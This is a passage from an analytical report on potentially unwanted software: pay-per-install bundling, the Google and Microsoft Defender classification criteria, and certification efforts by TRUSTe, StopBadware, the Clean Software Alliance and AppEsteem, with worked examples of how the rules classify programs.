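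For that reason, Kotzias and colleagues called their 54% a lower bound. But another step in their method raises the figure. They classed a company as a PUP maker if four engines flagged more than 5% of its signed files, then counted every computer with any program from that company. IObit, which makes a system cleanup tool, met the threshold with 6% of its files flagged. A computer would count toward the 54% even if its only program from a PUP maker was an IObit program that no engine had ever flagged. The figure is better understood as the share of computers with software from a PUP maker.

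The choice of threshold alone can greatly change the measured share of Android devices that encounter unwanted apps. Kotzias and colleagues had records from 12 million devices over four months in 2019. With a threshold of two engines, 24.3% of the devices had encountered an unwanted app. For the same devices, the share fell to 18.3% with four engines and 10.0% with 14. These figures include malware. PUPs alone had reached 11.1% of devices at the four-engine threshold.

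Paid installs made up a much smaller share of unwanted installs on Android than on Windows. The two commercial networks that the researchers could identify, ironSource and Digital Turbine, delivered 0.1% of unwanted installs. Even if every installer with an unexplained purpose was also paid to install apps, the share would be about 4%, compared with more than a quarter on Windows. The official Play store delivered 67% of unwanted installs, mainly because it delivered 87% of all installs. Only 0.6% of the apps it installed were unwanted, compared with 3.2% for alternative app stores.

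The study compares two different measures when it credits ironSource with cleaning up its practices. The Android figure, 0.3%, is the average share of unwanted programs among those ironSource's installers delivered. The Windows figure, 81%, comes from an earlier study and is the share of ironSource's own files that engines had flagged. The low Android figure is still good news, but we can't use the comparison to tell how far the company had improved.

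On phones, networks pay manufacturers and mobile carriers to include an installer before the phone is sold, so the buyer may never see an offer screen for it. Some manufacturers sign the installer with a key that gives it system privileges. An ordinary user can disable such an app but cannot remove it. Preinstalled apps with no clear purpose, which the researchers suspected of installing other apps for money, accounted for 6% of unwanted installs.

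### When the original developer hasn't agreed

Some networks let publishers make money from other people's free software as well as their own. Download portals, the large websites where people looked for such software, could do this on a huge scale. Kotzias and colleagues noted that Download.com ran its own PPI service. It asked developers who uploaded a program whether they wanted to earn money from it, and if they did, it wrapped the program with offers and distributed the result.

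Download.com sometimes bundled offers with software without the developer's agreement. In December 2011 Gordon Lyon, creator of the open-source network scanner Nmap, complained that the site was distributing Nmap without his approval in a wrapper that offered a toolbar and changed the browser's home page and search engine. He worried that users would blame Nmap for the changes to their browsers. CNET, which ran the site, apologized and said that bundling offers with open-source software had been a mistake.

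SourceForge, which hosts open-source projects, had a similar dispute over DevShare, a program it introduced in 2013 that let developers add third-party offers to their installers and share the revenue. GIMP's developers, who make a free image editor, left the site that year. In May 2015 they found that SourceForge had taken control of the old page for GIMP's Windows version and was distributing an installer with offers there. SourceForge replied that the page had been abandoned and that users could decline the offers. After widespread criticism, it promised to stop adding offers to projects without the developers' consent, and a new owner ended DevShare in early 2016.

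The usual five questions leave out the developer's consent, which was at issue in these disputes. A GIMP user could read the offer, decline it and still get a working copy of GIMP. The developer was the one with a grievance, because its reputation had brought the user to the page and it would get the complaints. Open-source licenses generally allow anyone to modify and redistribute a program, so the developers objected less to the copying than to the release of an altered package under their name. Makers of open-weight AI models are in much the same position when someone else publishes a derivative.

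### Google's rules

Google's *Unwanted Software Policy* covers most of these practices. It lists seven characteristics of unwanted software, five of which roughly match the usual questions about consent, disclosure, bundling, control and removal. The other two are promising something the program does not deliver, and collecting or sending private information without the user's knowledge.

Google's detailed rules are stricter than the coalition's. An installer must show the name and main functions of every program in a bundle, and the user must be able to skip the whole bundle or any part of it. The "Express Install" screen would probably fail, because one option covered eight programs and the user had no real chance to review them. Google also requires every program in a bundle to meet the policy, so a bundle that contains adware fails even if its video player is acceptable. Uninstalling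 a program must remove it completely and reverse its changes to other software.

Some of Google's rules address specific tricks used in paid bundling. Google prohibits programs from behaving differently in a virtual machine, which covers some of the evasion that Thomas and colleagues found. It also prohibits false claims that a plugin needs a new version, which covers the yellow Flash bar. Software makers must get permission from any third party whose program they bundle, and must not falsely imply that their software is official. Lyon and the GIMP developers would have been able to cite those last two rules.

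Google also wants programs to carry a valid signature, although the Windows study had used a signature on a flagged file to identify PUPs. Both uses make sense, since a signature only shows that a company put its name to the file, and that company may do little or no business. *An Analysis of Pay-per-Install Economics Using Entity Graphs* (Kotzias and Caballero, 2017) examined three Spanish PPI businesses, each controlling between 15 and 32 companies. Most of those companies had no employees and no revenue, and the researchers saw the businesses use them to obtain signing certificates. One business collected 85 certificates.

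As with the coalition's criteria, a maker can still comply with some of the rules by disclosing a behavior instead of stopping it. For example, a program may insert ads into other companies' web pages or redirect network traffic if that is its stated purpose.

The main difference from the coalition was that Google could apply its criteria at several points between the advertiser and the user, while vendors were free to ignore the coalition's published criteria. *Year one* (Abu Rajab, 2015), a post on Google's security blog, describes the company's measures. Besides the Safe Browsing warnings, Google made its search engine less likely to show sites with unwanted software and disabled ads that led to them. A separate program, the Chrome Cleanup Tool, removed unwanted software that was already installed. Google later extended the policy to phones in *Mobile Unwanted Software*.

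Abu Rajab reported that complaints about unwanted software fell from 40% of all Chrome complaints to 20% in about a year, and that Chrome was showing more than 5 million warnings a day. He still believed that one Chrome user in ten had hijacked settings or an ad injector. Google had a commercial interest in stopping this software, since ad injectors put their own ads on its search results and hijackers diverted its users to other search engines. That interest matched the users' interest here, which probably helps explain why Google put so much effort into the problem.

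### What became of the trade

The Spanish businesses' accounts show that the trade shrank soon after the vendors acted. Symantec announced in June 2014 that its products would start to flag PUPs, Microsoft applied stricter detection rules from 1 July, and Google introduced its Safe Browsing policy in August. At the largest of the companies, PPI revenue fell from €39.4 million in 2013 to €34 million in 2014 and €10 million in 2015. All three businesses lost money in 2015.

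Kotzias and Caballero acknowledged that timing alone doesn't prove cause, but they also found that new files from the two larger businesses became much rarer in a public malware collection between June and August 2014, just as the new rules took effect. Auditors of one company also named changes in Google's and Microsoft's policies as a main business risk. Together, these are good evidence that enforcement caused most of the damage. The three businesses also had thin margins, with €23 million of profit on €202.5 million of revenue in the years for which there were accounts, so a modest drop in successful installs could wipe out the profit.

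The company whose pay-per-install revenue had collapsed may have continued to rely on inattentive consent. In 2015 it launched a video streaming service with a free five-day trial that renewed automatically at $59.95 a month, when Netflix charged about $9. The service brought in €3.1 million in its first year.

The decline was also slower elsewhere than the Spanish accounts suggest. The 60 million weekly warnings date from the second half of 2015, a year after the crackdown. Around then, antivirus companies, platform owners and some of the bundlers formed the Clean Software Alliance to write standards for the trade. By 2023 the problem on Windows was much smaller. Google's *Thank you and goodbye to the Chrome Cleanup Tool* (2023) announced the tool's retirement after 80 million cleanups. Unwanted software had accounted for about 3% of Chrome complaints over the previous year, and only 0.06%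 of user-run scans in the latest month had found any.

The tool could find only software that Google already knew about, so 0.06% is a minimum. Google also reported that some unwanted software had moved from ordinary programs into browser extensions. Attackers don't need an offer screen to steal cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website, and Google reported that this kind of theft was increasing.

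## Microsoft's classification scheme

Microsoft makes both Windows and Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with it, so its criteria can decide what happens to a program on any computer where Defender is running. Microsoft publishes them on a page titled *How Microsoft identifies malware and potentially unwanted applications*. As of April 2026, the page had six classes besides clean software:

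| Class | What puts a program there | What happens for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Microsoft has too little data to judge it | A warning appears, but the user can still download and run it |
| Malware | It compromises the user's security | Defender tries to block it |
| Unwanted software | It fails a test of choice, control, installation, removal or advertising | Defender removes it |
| Tampering software | It lowers the security of the device, for example by disabling antivirus software or blocking updates | The page does not specify |
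| PUA | It fits one of seven categories | Depending on the settings, nothing visible, or a block and a notification |
| Vulnerable software | It has flaws that attackers can exploit | The page does not specify |

The unknown class exists because new malware is not discovered as soon as it is released. A legitimate program from a small developer can get the same warning as a new virus until Microsoft has enough data to tell them apart.

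The tampering software and vulnerable software categories both concern the security of the device and do not depend on the user's consent. Vulnerable software can come from a careful company that made a coding error. Drivers, the programs that let Windows operate hardware, get special attention because they have deep access to the system, and an attacker can use a flawed one to shut down critical processes. Microsoft's list of detection names includes "VulnerableDriver" for these cases.

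Two other classes, unwanted software and potentially unwanted applications (PUAs), have names that are easy to confuse. In a 2018 post about the scheme, Microsoft counted unwanted software as malware but put PUAs in a separate category, and it repeats on the current page that PUAs aren't malware. Moving a program from one class to the other therefore changes whether Microsoft considers it malware, which is the most important distinction in the scheme.

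### The tests for unwanted software

Microsoft wants software to keep users in control "through informed choices and accessible controls". It classifies software that doesn't "fully" do this as unwanted, so a single failure may be enough for that classification. But it describes most of its examples as things such software "might" do, which gives analysts some discretion.

The longest test is for lack of choice. Software has to tell the user prominently what it does and show when it is active. It fails if it hides its presence, installs or removes software without permission, gets around a consent dialog from Windows or the browser, falsely claims to come from Microsoft, or makes misleading claims about the computer's health. Software that records or transmits the user's activities must notify the user and get consent, and it shouldn't have a setting that hides the recording. That last rule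 covers monitoring tools that one person installs to watch another.

A program shows lack of control if it stops the user from changing browser settings, opens browser windows without authorization, or redirects web traffic or alters web pages without consent. Any program that changes the browser must also do so through the browser's own extension system, and if a browser has no such system, programs should not change it. This applies even if the user consents to the change, so the rule appears stricter than Google's on inserted ads.

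The rules on installation and removal require a program to get consent before it installs and to provide a clear way to uninstall or disable it. A program fails if it bundles other unwanted software, confuses people with pop-ups while they try to remove it, or bypasses the standard Windows list of installed programs. Unlike McAfee and Google, Microsoft doesn't require the uninstaller to undo changes to other settings, so the weather program could pass even if it left its search site as the home page after removal.

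The advertising rules cover only ads that appear outside the program itself. Microsoft's 2014 post *Adware: a New Approach* accepted that many programs use ads as a form of payment and promised not to assess ads inside a program. An ad anywhere else must have an obvious way to close it and must name the program that produced it, and that program needs an uninstall entry under exactly the same name. A logo or an abbreviation isn't clear enough, and neither is "Ads not by this site", because the user still doesn't know which program to remove. The current rules also require that ads look different from the web page around them, don't mislead, and don't start a download.

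The weather program doesn't label its pop-ups, and it mentions the home page change only deep in the license. Either problem would make it unwanted software. Its maker could fix both, but the program still wouldn't be clean, because pop-ups advertising other companies' products can make a program a PUA even if they are clearly labeled.

### The seven categories of PUA

Most of the PUA categories describe what a program is for or how it earns money, and a program can fit one without deceiving anybody:

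- Advertising software shows ads or surveys for other products outside its own window, including in web pages.
- Bundling software offers to install programs that another developer made or that it doesn't need in order to run.
- Marketing software monitors what users do and sends the records elsewhere for market research.
- Evasion software tries to avoid detection by security products, for example by behaving differently when one is present.
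- Software has a poor industry reputation if trusted security providers detect it with their own products.
- Torrent software creates or downloads files for peer-to-peer sharing (enterprise only).
- Cryptomining software uses the device to mine cryptocurrency (enterprise only).

Microsoft explained in its 2018 post that it included miners because it had noticed more legitimate ones on company networks, where they used up computing resources, possibly without the company's authorization. An employee may have installed the miner knowingly but without the employer's consent. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a home computer, whose owner and user are usually the same person. Even so, the 2018 list didn't mark anything as enterprise-only, and in 2021 Defender flagged torrent clients that people had deliberately installed.

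The effect of a PUA verdict depends on the settings. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, when blocking is on, Defender stops any attempt to download, move, run or install the file, quarantines it, and shows a notification that begins with "PUA:". In audit mode, it only writes an entry in the Windows event log. For home users of Windows 10, according to Microsoft's *Protect your PC from potentially unwanted applications*, the program is blocked but remains on the computer until the user chooses what to do with it.

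Microsoft's own documents give different default settings for blocking potentially unwanted apps. ITPro's *Windows 10 to start blocking potentially unwanted apps by default* reported in August 2021 that Microsoft was turning blocking on for everyone. In September 2026, Microsoft's page for home users said blocking was off by default but recommended that people "leave this feature on". The guide for administrators lists audit mode as the default for computers outside Microsoft's paid security services and block mode for many of those inside, but elsewhere it labels "off" as the default. Classifying a program as potentially unwanted may therefore block it on an office laptop but have no visible effect on a home computer.

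A security guide for US defense systems, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must be configured to block the Potentially Unwanted Application* (2026), requires administrators to turn on blocking of potentially unwanted applications rather than rely on the default setting. It rates the requirement's severity as "high".

### One PDF tool, changed one fact at a time

Consider an invented free PDF tool. Its installer offers a browser from another company on a screen with the browser's name, a plain description, and "Yes" and "No" buttons of equal size. The tool works without the browser, shows no ads and uninstalls cleanly. Each row below changes one fact about it and leaves the rest alone:

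| Change | Rule that applies | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bundling software | PUA |
| A hidden process keeps running after the user closes the tool | Software must show when it is active | Unwanted software |
| The installer bypasses the dialog that confirms a new default browser | Software must not circumvent consent dialogs | Unwanted software |
| The tool has no uninstaller | Software must use the standard way to uninstall | Unwanted software |
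| The browser offer disappears if the computer has another company's antivirus product | Evasion software | PUA |
| The installer offers nothing | None | Clean, or unknown while the tool is new |

The first row shows how strict the bundling category is. The user received an honest offer and could refuse it, which would probably satisfy Google, but Microsoft's definition depends on the offer itself, regardless of how the installer presents it. Under the current wording, the tool would remain a PUA even if its maker had also developed the browser, because a PDF tool doesn't need a browser to run.

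A hidden process makes the tool unwanted software whatever the process does. If the process also gave a stranger control of the computer, the tool would be a backdoor, which Microsoft classes as malware. An installer that got around the Windows prompt for administrator rights would also match "privilege escalation", which Microsoft lists under tampering software. The criteria page has no rule for a program that fits two classes.

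Read literally, the uninstaller rule would also cover a utility that runs from a single file and never installs anything. Microsoft probably doesn't intend that, since the user can remove the utility by deleting the file.

The evasion row is the strangest result. A missing uninstaller, which may be mere carelessness, puts the tool in a worse class than code written specifically to deceive antivirus products. This is because the tests for unwanted software measure what the user loses, and someone who never sees the browser offer hasn't lost anything. But evasion is better evidence about the maker's honesty than anything else in the table, as it was on the pay-per-install networks. Microsoft does treat stronger forms of evasion more severely. It classifies a program that disables the antivirus product as tampering software, and one that disguises its own code and purpose can be an "obfuscator".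 Both are types of malware.

The PDF tool's class can also change while its code stays the same. If the browser's developer releases a version that hijacks search settings, the browser becomes unwanted software, and so does the tool that installs it.

### How the criteria changed

Microsoft published early criteria for "potentially unwanted software" in 2005, before releasing its Windows AntiSpyware product. In *Spyware Taxonomy Evolving*, Cherry (2005) described them as an attempt to balance users' interests against those of developers with new business models, such as offering free software supported by ads.

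By 2012 Microsoft thought it was warning people about too much. In the conference talk *Make it tight, protect with might, and try not to hurt anyone*, Microsoft researcher Johnson (2013) explained that the company's products had flagged programs that were no threat on their own but might be a sign of some other problem. Microsoft wanted to protect customers without dictating their Windows experience, and Johnson's abstract added that the company did not want to be "the Internet-police".

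Under the old system, researchers gave each behavior a severity, and a program took the highest severity among its behaviors. Microsoft then dropped every behavior rated low or moderate, except those related to adware. A program with one low-severity behavior and one moderate-severity change to the browser used to be a "BrowserModifier" of moderate severity, but was considered clean after the revision. If it also had a high-severity behavior, it was rated high both before and after.

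Microsoft reduced its ten categories to five: adware, browser modifiers, misleading software, monitoring tools and software bundlers. It stopped detecting RealVNC, a commercial remote access program, and Miniftp, a configurable file server. It moved other programs to more fitting categories. SubSeven, for example, had been listed with RealVNC under remote access, but hackers had written it as a backdoor, so Microsoft reclassified it as one. The category now determined the severity, so researchers no longer had to rate each behavior separately. Johnson planned to measure whether researchers' verdicts became more consistent, and admitted that it would be harder to find out what customers thought.

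The revisions that followed mostly added rules, often in answer to a particular trick:

| In force from | New rule |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2014 | Ads outside a program need a close button, the program's name and a matching uninstall entry |
| 1 June 2015 | Ads must not mislead, blend into the web page or start a download |
| February 2016 | Cleaner programs must give details of the errors they report |
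| 31 March 2016 | Programs that create ads in a browser must use its extension system |
| 1 March 2018 | Programs must not use alarming messages to push a purchase |

The 2014 revision also changed how Defender handled adware. Previously, Defender let a detected program run until the user responded to an alert. Under the new rules, it stopped the program immediately, and the user could restore it. The people who had to act were now those who wanted the adware, who were probably fewer than those who didn't.

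Ad makers adapted by intercepting traffic between the browser and the internet, according to Shein and Johnson, two Microsoft researchers writing in December 2015. For example, they changed the computer's DNS settings, which determine where web addresses lead. The browser then did not display its usual warning about a change, and most users could not find the altered settings. Microsoft responded with the extension rule, which is harder to sidestep than a rule about labels because it prohibits a whole route into the browser.

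Microsoft tightened its rules on misleading ads in 2015. In 2016 it began to require cleaner programs to list the problems they claimed to find, so that users could check them. Some makers then relied on pressuring users. Microsoft's 2018 rule, as announced, covered programs that reported errors in an alarming way and required the user to make a payment or take some other action, such as completing a survey or subscribing to a newsletter, to fix them. Two further warning signs were a claim that nothing else would fix the problem and a deadline for acting.

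A year later Tanmay Ganacharya, who ran Windows Defender's research group, claimed that the rule had protected tens of millions of customers. That figure is Microsoft's own, and it's not clear how many of those customers would have paid. He said in The Daily Swig's *Tens of millions of users said to have benefited from Redmond’s anti-crapware* that most of the blocked programs had been marketed as system optimizers. The current page reduces the 2018 rule to a single line about alarming claims and required payment, and omits the deadline and the claim that nothing else would help.

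The PUA class developed separately. It began in 2015 as an optional feature for businesses, and eWeek's *Microsoft Targets Unwanted Windows Apps in the Enterprise* reported that Microsoft then defined a PUA as an unwanted bundler or something it bundled. By 2018 the class had seven categories, which covered torrent clients and miners, although these are much like the file server that Microsoft had stopped detecting a few years earlier. The PUA class let Microsoft flag such programs, without calling them malware, for administrators who wanted to know about them. "Program", a category that Johnson's revision had emptied, is also back among the detection names for unwanted software.

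The definition of bundling has also changed. In 2018 it covered offers of software "not digitally signed by the same entity". An analyst can check a signature in seconds, but a pay-per-install business could in principle have avoided the definition by signing the offered programs itself. The current definition depends on who developed the offered software and whether the main program needs it. Signing the programs no longer avoids the definition, but analysts have to use more judgment. Microsoft's guide for administrators still had the older wording in July 2025.

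Microsoft promised a different approach to the same problem in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026). Windows itself would ask the user when an app tries to install other unintended software, and the user could change the answer later. Microsoft plans to introduce the changes in phases, starting with tools that let users and administrators see what their apps do. If the system works as described, the company that profits from the browser offer will no longer control the only screen on which the user can refuse it. The prompt still would not help people who habitually click "Yes" to everything, or whom a website has already misled.

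### Verdicts that depend on other vendors

"Poor industry reputation" is the only PUA category that doesn't describe a property of the program. Microsoft's definition mentions "trusted security providers" but doesn't name them or specify how many must agree.

Suppose a vendor wrongly flags the PDF tool. Microsoft sees the detection and flags the tool for its reputation, and a third company sees both detections and adds its own. When the tool's maker appeals to the first vendor, that vendor finds that two respected competitors apparently agree with it. Vendors can easily see Microsoft's PUA verdicts because Microsoft began publishing them on VirusTotal in March 2018. A vendor that borrows another's verdict also adopts the standards behind it, and companies such as Malwarebytes have their own criteria, which may be stricter than Microsoft's.

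Copying can make agreement look like much stronger evidence than it is. If four vendors each had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clean program and judged independently, all four would flag about one clean program in 160,000. If three of them simply copied the first, that would rise to one in 20. This matters for studies that count a program as unwanted when four engines flag it, as Kotzias and colleagues did. Microsoft's published PUA verdicts can't have inflated that study's Windows figures, because its Windows records ended in 2014, but other vendors may have copied one another.

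Still, Microsoft has good reason to consider what other vendors detect. Each company sees only part of what is in circulation, and some pay-per-install offers avoided particular antivirus products. If an offer avoided Microsoft's, Defender might never have encountered it, and another vendor's detection could have been the only sign of it. Microsoft also uses such detections only for its PUA class, where a mistaken label harms the developer less than a mistaken malware verdict would.

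The poor-reputation category is harder to defend when it is the only basis for a detection. Ganacharya told The Daily Swig that a developer who makes an application comply with the criteria should no longer see it detected. A developer can add a missing uninstaller, but one with a bad reputation has no rule to comply with and must first persuade the other vendors. The developer may also see only the general label "PUA", because Microsoft has specific detection names for several categories, such as "PUATorrent" and "PUABundler", but none for poor reputation.

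Microsoft also warned developers that one file's bad reputation spreads to every file signed with the same certificate. It also considers which programs a file installs and which ones appear on the same machines, although it noted that not all of these associations lead to detection. The certificate rule makes sense against businesses like the Spanish pay-per-install companies. Appearing on the same machines is much weaker evidence, because any popular program, such as a PDF tool, will share some machines with adware.

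Other vendors' detections are a good reason for Microsoft to examine a program. Using them to label the program would be fairer if Microsoft also had to identify an objectionable behavior itself, or if it removed the label once the original vendor withdrew its detection.

### Changes without notice

Microsoft reserves the right to change its classifications "without prior notice or announcement". An older version of the criteria, preserved in Ink's forum post *MPC*, has almost the same wording.

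The case for letting Microsoft change its criteria without advance notice rests on Edelman's argument that offenders respond to a list of banned practices with new ones. Ad makers did this when they moved from browser extensions to intercepting traffic. If Microsoft had to announce every change months ahead, each new trick would be allowed for a guaranteed period, and offenders would learn from the announcement when to move on.

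The argument against it is that developers can't plan around rules that may change at any time, and the criteria page doesn't mark what has changed. The wider definition of bundling, for example, could cost an honest maker of a PDF tool real money. Windows is also too large for most developers to avoid, with Windows 11 alone running on more than a billion devices. Microsoft also competes with some of the companies it judges. It makes the Edge browser, so it has an interest in how it classifies an installer that offers someone else's browser.

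Microsoft has often given notice in practice. Developers had three months to prepare for the 2014 adware rules and slightly more for the 2016 extension rule. Microsoft therefore seems not to need the clause for rules about disclosed, commercial behavior by companies that put their names on their software. The clause is easy to defend for malware, because advance notice would mostly help attackers.

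Developers can appeal through an online portal, and Microsoft promises a review and feedback. But in November, VectorRoute (2026) complained in *Official route to request Defender detection review* that Defender had quarantined two newly built programs as a Trojan horse, and that the portal would not accept an appeal without a copy of the file, when the copies were in quarantine. The developer had compared the builds and found no malicious change, but acknowledged that this didn't prove the detection wrong.

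## Certification programs run by industry groups

Microsoft writes and applies its own criteria. An outside body could instead publish one set of rules for everyone and tell developers in advance whether a program passes. The Anti-Spyware Coalition refused to certify anything, but TRUSTe, StopBadware, the Clean Software Alliance and AppEsteem have each tried some version of this. Only AppEsteem is clearly still doing so in 2026.

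### TRUSTe's list of approved adware

In November 2005, TRUSTe, a nonprofit that sold privacy seals to websites, announced the Trusted Download Program, a whitelist of adware and other downloadable software that met its standards. Software makers paid to apply. eWeek named AOL, Yahoo, CNET, Verizon and the security vendor Computer Associates as backers.

TRUSTe's requirements included opt-in consent before the download, clear uninstall instructions and ads labeled with the program's name, according to ClickZ's *TRUSTe to Police Adware*. It took its list of prohibited behaviors from the coalition's 2005 definitions. Adweek reported that adware makers also had to get consent from their existing users. That was probably expensive for companies that had acquired many of those users through bundles.

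AppLabs, a testing company, helped TRUSTe check the software. TRUSTe released the first whitelist, which had eight programs, in February 2007, more than a year after the announcement. According to ClickZ's *WhenU, Coupons and Others Get TRUSTe Nod*, the programs came from seven companies, including the adware firm WhenU. Each approval covered only a particular version. TRUSTe (2007) said every successful applicant had changed its software or its disclosures, so a maker that fell short could apparently make changes and pass.

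TRUSTe aimed the whitelist at portals and advertisers more than at antivirus companies. eWeek's *Major Sites Will Certify Adware Downloads* reported that the sponsors would not distribute unlisted programs or accept advertising from adware makers that didn't comply. ClickZ, however, reported that most participants had not yet decided how to use the list. Even so, the prospect of losing Yahoo and AOL led 180solutions and another adware company, Direct Revenue, to promise changes on the day of the announcement. It is unclear when or why TRUSTe closed the program.

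### StopBadware's public warnings

John Palfrey of Harvard's Berkman Center and Jonathan Zittrain of the Oxford Internet Institute founded StopBadware in 2006. Companies and individuals funded it through donations, and its supporters included Google, Lenovo and Sun Microsystems. It published reports on programs that broke its guidelines instead of awarding seals.

StopBadware's *Software Guidelines* classified a program as "badware" if its behavior was deceptive or irreversible, even if the user had consented. A program was also badware if it did something potentially objectionable without first disclosing it prominently in non-technical language and then getting the user's affirmative consent to "that aspect of the application". The weather program would count as badware under the second rule, because its user clicked "I agree" once for the whole license and never agreed specifically to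 the home page change.

Alex Eckelberry declined to join the Anti-Spyware Coalition because adware makers could point to its standard, but he later sat on StopBadware's board. The two decisions are consistent because a group that only names offenders gives software makers no endorsement to display.

StopBadware later shifted its attention from programs to websites. Google and other companies compiled blacklists of dangerous sites, and the owner of a listed site could ask StopBadware for a review independent of the company that had flagged it. StopBadware dissolved in 2020.

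### The Clean Software Alliance

The Clean Software Alliance (CSA), a trade association of security vendors and bundlers, launched in the fall of 2015. Dennis Batchelder helped start it while he worked at Microsoft. Sophos reported that the alliance's draft guidelines were meant to separate acceptable from malicious behavior where the distinction had been vague. The alliance also planned to attach a cryptographic tag to every bundle and component, so that a security vendor could trace an unwanted program to the company that supplied it. This would have been useful in a pay-per-install chain, where the advertiser, the network and the publisher can all blame one another.

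Little came of either plan. In May 2018 SecurityWeek's *Behind the Scenes in the Deceptive App Wars* found that the CSA's website listed no members and gave no indication of how it would enforce its guidelines. Its only published report was an attack on AppEsteem, the company Batchelder had since founded. Batchelder told SecurityWeek that the CSA had "never finished forming". He had fallen out with the CSA by then, but SecurityWeek's own findings support him. The CSA gave antivirus companies no list of tested programs and issued no verdicts that developers could appeal. It later commented on AppEsteem's rules and published another critical report in July 2024. It is unclear whether the CSA is still active.

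### AppEsteem's two lists

Batchelder founded AppEsteem in 2016 to certify consumer software for a fee. In March 2017 it added a public list of "Deceptors", programs that broke its most important rules. Jia and Batchelder (2017) wrote in *No Deceptors allowed* that they wanted the list to make deception painful for software makers, and that their certification customers needed support against competitors who didn't follow the same rules. The list was therefore partly a service to those customers from the beginning. A year later AppEsteem (2018) had listed almost 300 programs, most of them system optimizers, and reported that a quarter of the listed programs had been cleaned up.

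Automated tools and then human researchers examine each program submitted for certification. If the program meets every requirement, AppEsteem certifies that version and monitors it afterwards. The maker of a listed program can fix it and get a free re-evaluation, but AppEsteem conducts that review as well as the original listing.

Antivirus companies receive both lists free, as data feeds. They don't have to follow the lists, and AppEsteem invites them to detect a certified program that breaks the company's own criteria and explain why. AppEsteem also runs a monthly test of how well antivirus products block Deceptors and allow certified programs. Companies can explain their disagreements, and products that pass may display a "Deceptor Fighter" logo. TotalAV (2020) advertised that it had blocked 97% of Deceptors. Antivirus companies have a commercial reason to agree with AppEsteem, so their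 agreement is weaker evidence that a program is bad.

### Turning "clear disclosure" into a test

AppEsteem's rulebook had 131 requirements in August 2026. Breaking any of the 57 "Deceptor-level" rules can put a program on the list, while the other 74 matter only for certification. The rulebook appears in full in AppEsteem's *ACR Compliance Skill for AI Coding Tools, and the complete ACR reference*, where "ACR" means an application compliance requirement. Each entry gives the rule, its intent and instructions for developers, and many add notes for testers. Those notes often turn a matter of opinion into something a tester can count or look for:

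| General principle | Rule | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure must be clear | ACR-046 | Whether the user can see it without scrolling, and whether any disclosure about payments, system changes or reduced security is close to the button |
| Refusing must be easy | ACR-055 | Whether declining takes more actions than accepting |
| Users must choose what they install | ACR-071 | Whether one click accepts several offers |
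| Removal must be easy | ACR-124 | Whether the uninstaller shows more than one confirmation prompt |
| Claims must not alarm people | ACR-003 | Whether scan results contain words such as "problems", "errors" or "obsolete" |

The weather program fails ACR-046 because its user would have to scroll through the license to find the home page change, so an analyst doesn't need to decide whether the license was "clear". The program would also fail ACR-119 if its paid search site remained after the user removed the program.

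AppEsteem often raised a rule to Deceptor level after seeing a particular trick. Its *Updated Deceptor Requirements* (2017) explains that AppEsteem raised ACR-071 to that level because bundlers were "grouping" offers behind a single accept button, as on the "Express Install" screen.

Offers during installation get a longer test. In a post about ACR-013, which it began to enforce in April 2023, AppEsteem's *Residential Proxies* blog page breaks the rule into five questions. An offer violates it if:

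1. It appears during a task the user has already committed to, such as an installation.
2. The user must answer or wait before continuing.
3. Accepting it installs another program silently.
4. That program is neither related nor essential to the first one.
5. The installer did not get explicit consent to show the offer immediately beforehand.

The hypothetical PDF tool, which honestly offers a browser, would violate ACR-013 if the browser then installed silently. Unlike Microsoft, AppEsteem gives the maker several ways to keep the offer. The maker could show it after the installation finishes, let the user ignore it, or open the browser's own installer when the user accepts. But the current rule doesn't mention silent installation, so a strict tester might reject the last option.

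AppEsteem also restricts who may ask for consent. It found an installer for Recuva, a file recovery tool, that offered the Opera browser with fine print about making Opera the default. AppEsteem holds that only Opera can get informed consent for that change, either during its own installation or afterwards. Under this rule, a browser maker can't use the common defense in paid bundling that the user already gave permission in another company's installer.

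Precise rules can also give odd results. The notes to ACR-003 treat the listed words as violations "regardless of context or tone", so a disk checker that found real errors apparently couldn't call them errors. The specific rules also don't cover every way of misleading people, so a general rule, ACR-014, prohibits the rest. This leaves AppEsteem some of the discretion that adware companies disliked in the coalition's risk model.

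AppEsteem now distributes the rulebook as a set of instructions for AI coding tools, so developers can check their own programs. It warns that a code review can't show what an advertising network will serve or what a call center will tell customers, and that passing the review isn't certification.

ACR-004, the rule on free scans by system utilities, angered developers most. In August 2018, an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2018) called it a "death sentence" for independent publishers, because they could not charge for fixing scan results if they sold an ongoing service. The piece overstated the effect. By December, EnigmaSoft's *SpyHunter, Anti-Malware Remediation App, Certified by AppEsteem* (2018) had announced that SpyHunter met the requirements, including ACR-004. Under the current version of the rule, a maker can charge for temporary fixes after a fully functional free trial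 of at least 24 hours.

### When the certified company pays

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* (2006), Benjamin Edelman argued that certifiers are particularly unlikely to set tough rules when they earn money from each certificate and nothing from a rejection. Adverse selection can make this worse, because a seal may be worth more to a dubious company than to one people already trust, which gives dubious companies more reason to apply.

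Suppose that 50 of 1,000 websites are untrustworthy. Fifteen of those apply for a seal, along with 95 of the other 950. If the certifier can't tell them apart and approves every applicant, the seal is a reason to trust a site less, because 14% of the sites with a seal are untrustworthy, compared with 4% of the sites without one.

*Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this pattern in TRUSTe's privacy seals by comparing them with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The difference remained significant among complex commercial sites alone, so it did not arise merely because such sites are riskier and more likely to want a seal.

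In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures don't establish how trustworthy the certified sites were. In the example above, a 12% rejection rate would remove 13 applicants. The untrustworthy share of the remaining sites would be about 2% if all 13 were untrustworthy, but would stay near 14% if TRUSTe rejected applicants at random. A better defense is that the seal covered privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor also considered other risks, such as unwanted downloads. But a visitor who sees a seal with "trust" in its name may reasonably expect it to cover more than privacy.

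Edelman's evidence is about websites, so it doesn't show that TRUSTe approved bad software. In a statement quoted by Datamation, TRUSTe presented its forthcoming download program as a response to adware and spyware. The program included hands-on testing, but it depended on fees from the companies it evaluated. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had deceived consumers through its privacy seal program.

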